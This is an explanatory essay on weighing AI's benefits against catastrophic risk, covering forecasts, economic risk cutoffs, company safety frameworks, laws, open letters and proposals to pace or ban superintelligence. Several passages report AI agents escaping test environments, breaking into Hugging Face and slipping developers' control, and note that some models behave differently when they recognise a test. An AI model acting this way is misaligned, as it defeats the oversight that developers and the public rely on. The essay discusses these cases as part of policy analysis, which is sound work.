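Continued survival provides some evidence, but only against the most extreme estimates. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two forecasts, a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within three years and a 10 percent chance within ten. After three years without a catastrophe, credence in the first should fall from 50 to about 24 percent. If the forecasts are instead 10 percent and 1 percent within ten years, ten years without a catastrophe should lower credence in the higher one only from 50 to about 48 percent. Yet the difference between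 1 and 10 percent is large enough to reverse the recommendation in many of the economic models.

Researchers can instead test forecasters on nearer events. Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2 percent and the experts at about 9 percent, and an AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only a weak reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk less, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on extinction.

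Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Some participants in the 2023 survey had similar doubts. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven later regretted answering because the questions never specified how extinction would happen. These critics are right that the percentages are not measurements, but that doesn't mean the risk is small. Anyone who decides to go ahead is relying on some estimate of it, even an unstated one.

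Narrower questions are easier to answer with evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, and also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evaluators can base such judgments on what particular models can do, but the judgments soon go out of date when progress is fast.

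### Whether slow adoption limits both benefit and harm

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that either the huge benefits or the catastrophe will come suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners had rearranged the buildings and retrained the workers.

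Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that many hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers checked such a program, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and experiences like this make hospitals cautious.

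Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to harm. They argue that a system gets power only when people give it access to money, machines or data, and that people will not give much to a system that has failed at smaller tasks. A machine that takes instructions absurdly literally should therefore lose its users' trust long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. They would rather make society better able to withstand failures than drastically restrict who can build AI.

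So far, the evidence on benefits largely supports them. Adjusted US total factor productivity barely grew in the year to early 2026, and access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did very well on its own. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra also fits their expectation that companies have reasons to hold back unreliable systems.

Their case is weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. METR's finding suggests this is already speeding up progress, so capability could advance a long way while the rest of the economy is still adapting to older models.

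Harm may also need far less adoption than benefit does. Thousands of firms have to change how they work to raise a country's productivity, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face was a single system still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage was limited and the company learned from it, which is how they expect safety to improve. Their argument works for failures preceded by smaller warnings, but it is weaker for a system that behaves well while the stakes are low, and some models already behave differently when they recognize a test.

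### The largest benefits and the largest risks

Jones points out that AI is most dangerous in the same scenarios where it is most beneficial, because both the benefits and the dangers depend on how powerful it becomes. A system that can only draft emails will not cure aging or wipe out humanity. Estimates of benefit and risk should therefore assume equally powerful AI.

Weighing AI's benefits against its risks is misleading if the two estimates assume very different levels of capability. By Jones's rule, the highest yearly risk worth accepting at today's incomes is roughly the yearly growth from AI divided by six. That is 0.15 percent for growth of 0.9 percentage points and about 1.7 percent for growth of 10 points. Someone who combined the 0.9 points with Hubinger's risk of about 1 percent a year would reject AI, but they would be weighing the benefits of a useful office tool against the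 dangers of a superintelligence. The opposite mistake is to combine 10 points with the low risk from Anthropic's July models, which would lead someone to accept AI by counting the benefits of a superintelligence but only the dangers of an office tool.

Averaging over possible worlds can cause the same mistake. Suppose the future is worth 100 without AI, and that weak and powerful AI are equally likely. Weak AI poses no extinction risk and raises the value to 102. Powerful AI raises it to 150 if people survive, but has a 36 percent chance of killing everyone.

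| | Risk of extinction | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 0% | 102 | 102 |
| Powerful AI | 36% | 150 | 96 |
| True average of the two | – | – | 99 |
| Average risk with average benefit | 18% | 126 | 103.3 |

Someone who averages the two columns first and then multiplies gets 0.82 × 126, or 103.3, and goes ahead. The true expected value is 99, which is worse than having no AI. In general, if p is the risk and V the value if people survive, then

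expected value = (1 − average p) × (average V) − covariance of p and V.

The covariance is positive when high risks and high benefits tend to occur together, so ignoring it makes AI look better than it is. Here the covariance is 4.3, which is the whole difference between the two answers.

The example also shows why it helps to find out how powerful a system is before using it. People who could tell the two kinds apart would use the weak AI and decline the powerful one, for an expected value of (102 + 100) ÷ 2 = 101. They would need reliable tests and the ability to stop, and faster progress leaves less time for both.

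AI can become more beneficial without becoming equally more risky. Software that reads breast X-rays, for example, can become much more accurate without becoming any better at escaping human control. Russell's redesign is meant to make powerful general systems safer too.

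## From 2023: who decides how much risk to accept

The economists' risk cutoffs assume a single planner who chooses for everyone. In practice, a few companies choose when to train and release powerful systems, and since 2023 a series of open letters has disputed their right to do so.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers, who included Russell and Elon Musk, wrote that decisions about risking control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No leading lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

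In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained why OpenAI kept building AI anyway. They expected tremendous benefits and doubted that anyone could stop the technology, since it was getting cheaper to build every year and preventing it would require "something like a global surveillance regime".

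The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Russell supported, went beyond a pause and called for a prohibition until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and control it. Public buy-in would matter even if every expert thought the risk was tiny, because it concerns who has the right to accept the risk.

### Private gain and shared risk

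A company can profit from a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a superintelligence would bring $100 trillion in benefits if it works, but has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10,000 trillion, or $1.25 million for each of 8 billion people. The developer would keep $30 trillion of the benefit, while its 8,000 owners and employees would bear one-millionth of the loss.

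| | Gain if it works | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $30 trillion | $0.01 trillion | +$29.4 trillion |
| Everyone else | $70 trillion | almost $10,000 trillion | −$131.4 trillion |
| Total | $100 trillion | $10,000 trillion | −$102 trillion |

A planner acting for everyone would refuse any risk above about 1 percent, while the developer would accept almost any risk if it counted only its own money.

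Real executives would also die in the catastrophe, and their money would then be useless, but they run the same risk as everyone else for a much larger reward. Jones values a life at $10 million, so for a typical American a 2 percent chance of death is equivalent to losing $200,000. An AI worth $50,000 to that person doesn't justify the risk, but a founder who expects to make billions may decide that it does.

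Courts can correct this for ordinary accidents by making companies pay for the harm they cause. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue it.

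Competition can push even an unselfish developer into the gamble. Suppose the developer cares about everyone equally and would normally refuse a bet with an expected result of −$102 trillion. A rival with a 3 percent risk of catastrophe is 90 percent likely to launch if the developer holds back. The rival's launch has an expected result of

0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 10,000 = −203,

so holding back is worth 0.9 × (−203), or about −$183 trillion. Launching first is better, provided that it stops the rival. An agreement that neither will launch is better still, with an expected result of 0.

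This reasoning depends on the rival really being more careless. If each company wrongly believes that about the other, both will race to prevent a danger that exists only because they are racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Governments can fall into the same trap, with military advantage as a further incentive.

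### Consent, and the cost of making people wait

Häggström's demand for majority consent would apply even if the odds were good. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even when the operation would probably help, and the same principle applies to launching a superintelligence, which would affect everyone. Airline passengers accept the risk of a crash when they board, but people outside the AI companies cannot opt out of the risk from a superintelligence.

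Taken literally, the objection would give each of 8 billion people a veto, which nobody demands for ordinary risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them. Most pedestrians accept this because the danger is small, they use the roads too, and they can vote out the people who set the speed limits. These reasons don't apply to a launch like the one in the example, which carries a large risk and sends much of the gain to one company.

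Supporters of continued AI development reply that nobody asked the sick whether they wanted to wait. About 62 million people die each year. If an advanced AI would have prevented 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 620,000 more deaths, many of them in countries whose people can't vote on a ban passed in Washington.

The same arithmetic can also favor waiting. A 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction amounts to an expected 800,000 deaths among people now alive. On these invented numbers, a year's delay that lowers the risk by that much saves more lives than it loses. The comparison counts all deaths equally, whereas many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A society can also end a delay it regrets but can't reverse an extinction, although the delay is just as final for a patient who dies in the meantime. The reply shows that waiting also needs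 a justification, but not that a company is entitled to make the choice.

### A ceiling on risk

Russell favors a rule under which a regulator would set the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, and developers would have to show that their system falls below it before going ahead. He compares this to nuclear power, where US regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the core, and plant operators must support their safety case with detailed analysis.

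The limit on extinction risk would have to be far lower than the limit for a meltdown, because people can recover from a meltdown. If it were 1 in 100 million per year, for example, a system with Hubinger's estimated risk of about 1 percent a year would be a million times over the limit.

Nobody could demonstrate such a low risk just by running the system and waiting. N years without a catastrophe would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the yearly risk is below about 3 ÷ N, so demonstrating a risk below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million years without one. Nuclear engineers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and combine the figures, but neural networks have no such parts with known failure rates.

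For today's systems, the ceiling would therefore work much like a ban. Russell intends this, because he wants builders to switch to designs whose safety they can prove. The rule depends on a value judgment that doubt should count against the builder and an estimate that provably safe designs are possible. It also ignores the size of the benefits, whereas Jones's cutoffs rise when AI is expected to lengthen lives.

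### Thresholds in company policies and in law

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the probability of disaster. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks. It promised safeguards during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability.

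Testing whether a model can break into a network is much easier than estimating its chance of ending the world. The approach relies on tests revealing dangerous abilities early enough, and on the company obeying its own rules. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a company will sometimes hold back a model that falls short of its own standard. But OpenAI wrote the framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so competition can weaken the rules meant to restrain it.

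Legislators have also had to define which risks their laws cover. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that harm from the most capable models could spread widely through society. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" by the number of casualties and the amount of damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

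| Rule | Harm that counts | Training compute that brings a model under the rule | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | no fixed amount | none stated |
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | more than 10²⁶ operations | none stated |
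| EU AI Act | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale | systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations | none stated |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, but neither law sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Developers still largely decide that, though now in writing and under regulators' oversight.

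Compute thresholds can also go out of date, because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who attributes much of the acceleration in AI research to such efficiency gains. A model trained below California's threshold could therefore be as capable as the ones legislators had in mind.

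### The employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it in early August. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

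In an open letter, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The request is modest enough that people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign it. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need "at some point in the future". The letter rests on the judgment that companies and governments could not improvise a slowdown once they urgently needed one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, agrees, and expects that without preparation they would either fail to coordinate or use much worse methods.

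Amodei wanted to begin sooner. In June, he proposed requiring tests of advanced models and letting the government block dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole.

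The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. People could use that time to examine the model. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Even 90 days is far shorter than the 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's example, but the wait would repeat with each big advance.

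Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can make the risks very small. He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build it. That is a fair criticism of any model that assumes constant risk. But his plan depends heavily on the estimate that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, which leaves that judgment with a company that profits from continuing.

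He also admits a tension in Anthropic's attempt to start a "Race to the Top", in which its safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals then copy those practices. The strategy works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

### Limits on how capable AI can become

On November 30, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Their position had changed since 2023, when they and Sutskever stressed how hard it would be to stop the creation of superintelligence.

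Under their plan, labs would agree on limits to how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become, and would pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bases the plan on the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment". People could lose their power to a machine that treats them very well, so this belief is a reason to limit even a superintelligence with the right goals.

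Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is hard to answer until somebody proposes a number for the first limit.

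OpenAI proposed perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. On OpenAI's private code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is the usual natural one. Models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of about 2.1. Pachocki places the next important range at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7.

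Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but found three faults with using loss as a limit. One is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5, the less capable model, first.

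A company could also change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. And a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Goodhart's law applies to regulated companies too. Loss is a proxy for capability, so a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to raise capability in ways that don't show up in the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability can rise this way. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If leading labs followed the same pattern, a cap would at most halve the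 speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that they would, because companies under a cap would put all their effort into raising capability without lowering loss.

Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it seems. Kaplan would add measures of how capable a finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Each lab currently calculates its loss on its own code, so their numbers aren't comparable. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators, which would make cheating harder. He mainly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he judges each measure by whether it would warn of that.

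### A ban, and the charge of regulatory capture

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the government to set the limit in law. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who violated the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty." Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

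Their definition of superintelligence is much broader than Good's 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people "in domain after domain", so a court might find that the ban applies to products now on sale.

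Sanders and Casar, like Russell, put the burden of proof on developers, but they give the decision to elected officials and their appointees. Their position makes sense if private companies have no right to take this risk and if the danger from American labs is greater than the danger from whoever overtakes them. Amodei disputes the second point. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on other countries joining. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban instead.

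David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejects both the ban and the slower pace. He has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Two months earlier, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported his view that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he also asked why companies needed government permission to slow down.

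As in the example of the two rivals, a company that slows down alone may lose the market to a less careful one without making anybody safer. Yet Sacks has a point, because companies can act alone. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Such pauses are likely to be short as long as only one company pauses.

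People outside the administration also suspect regulatory capture. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs to keep its place in what is effectively an oligopoly. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

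A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, so its motive doesn't settle whether the rule is good. A more useful test is who would pay to comply. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it is unlikely to protect big companies from small ones. A licensing system that only a giant company could afford would deserve more suspicion. Sacks's position rests on the estimate that the danger is overblown. If it isn't, leaving safety to developers also leaves them the choice in the first example, where they gain $29 trillion from a bet that costs everyone else $131 trillion.

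### What the public wants

Sacks suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the September alarm, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Whether or not it was, public concern about AI predates that alarm. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

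The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI directly in a poll it released with the October 2025 statement. Sixty-four percent of US adults said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favored developing it as fast as possible. The exact figure deserves some caution because the institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time and "proven safe" is an appealing phrase, but the Pew and Gallup surveys point in the same direction.

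These answers support putting the burden of proof on developers. They don't show what level of proof people would accept, or how many years they would wait for a cure in exchange for that proof. Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people who would share the risk.

In the United States, the question is moving to Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump, who could veto such a bill, has dismissed calls for regulation.
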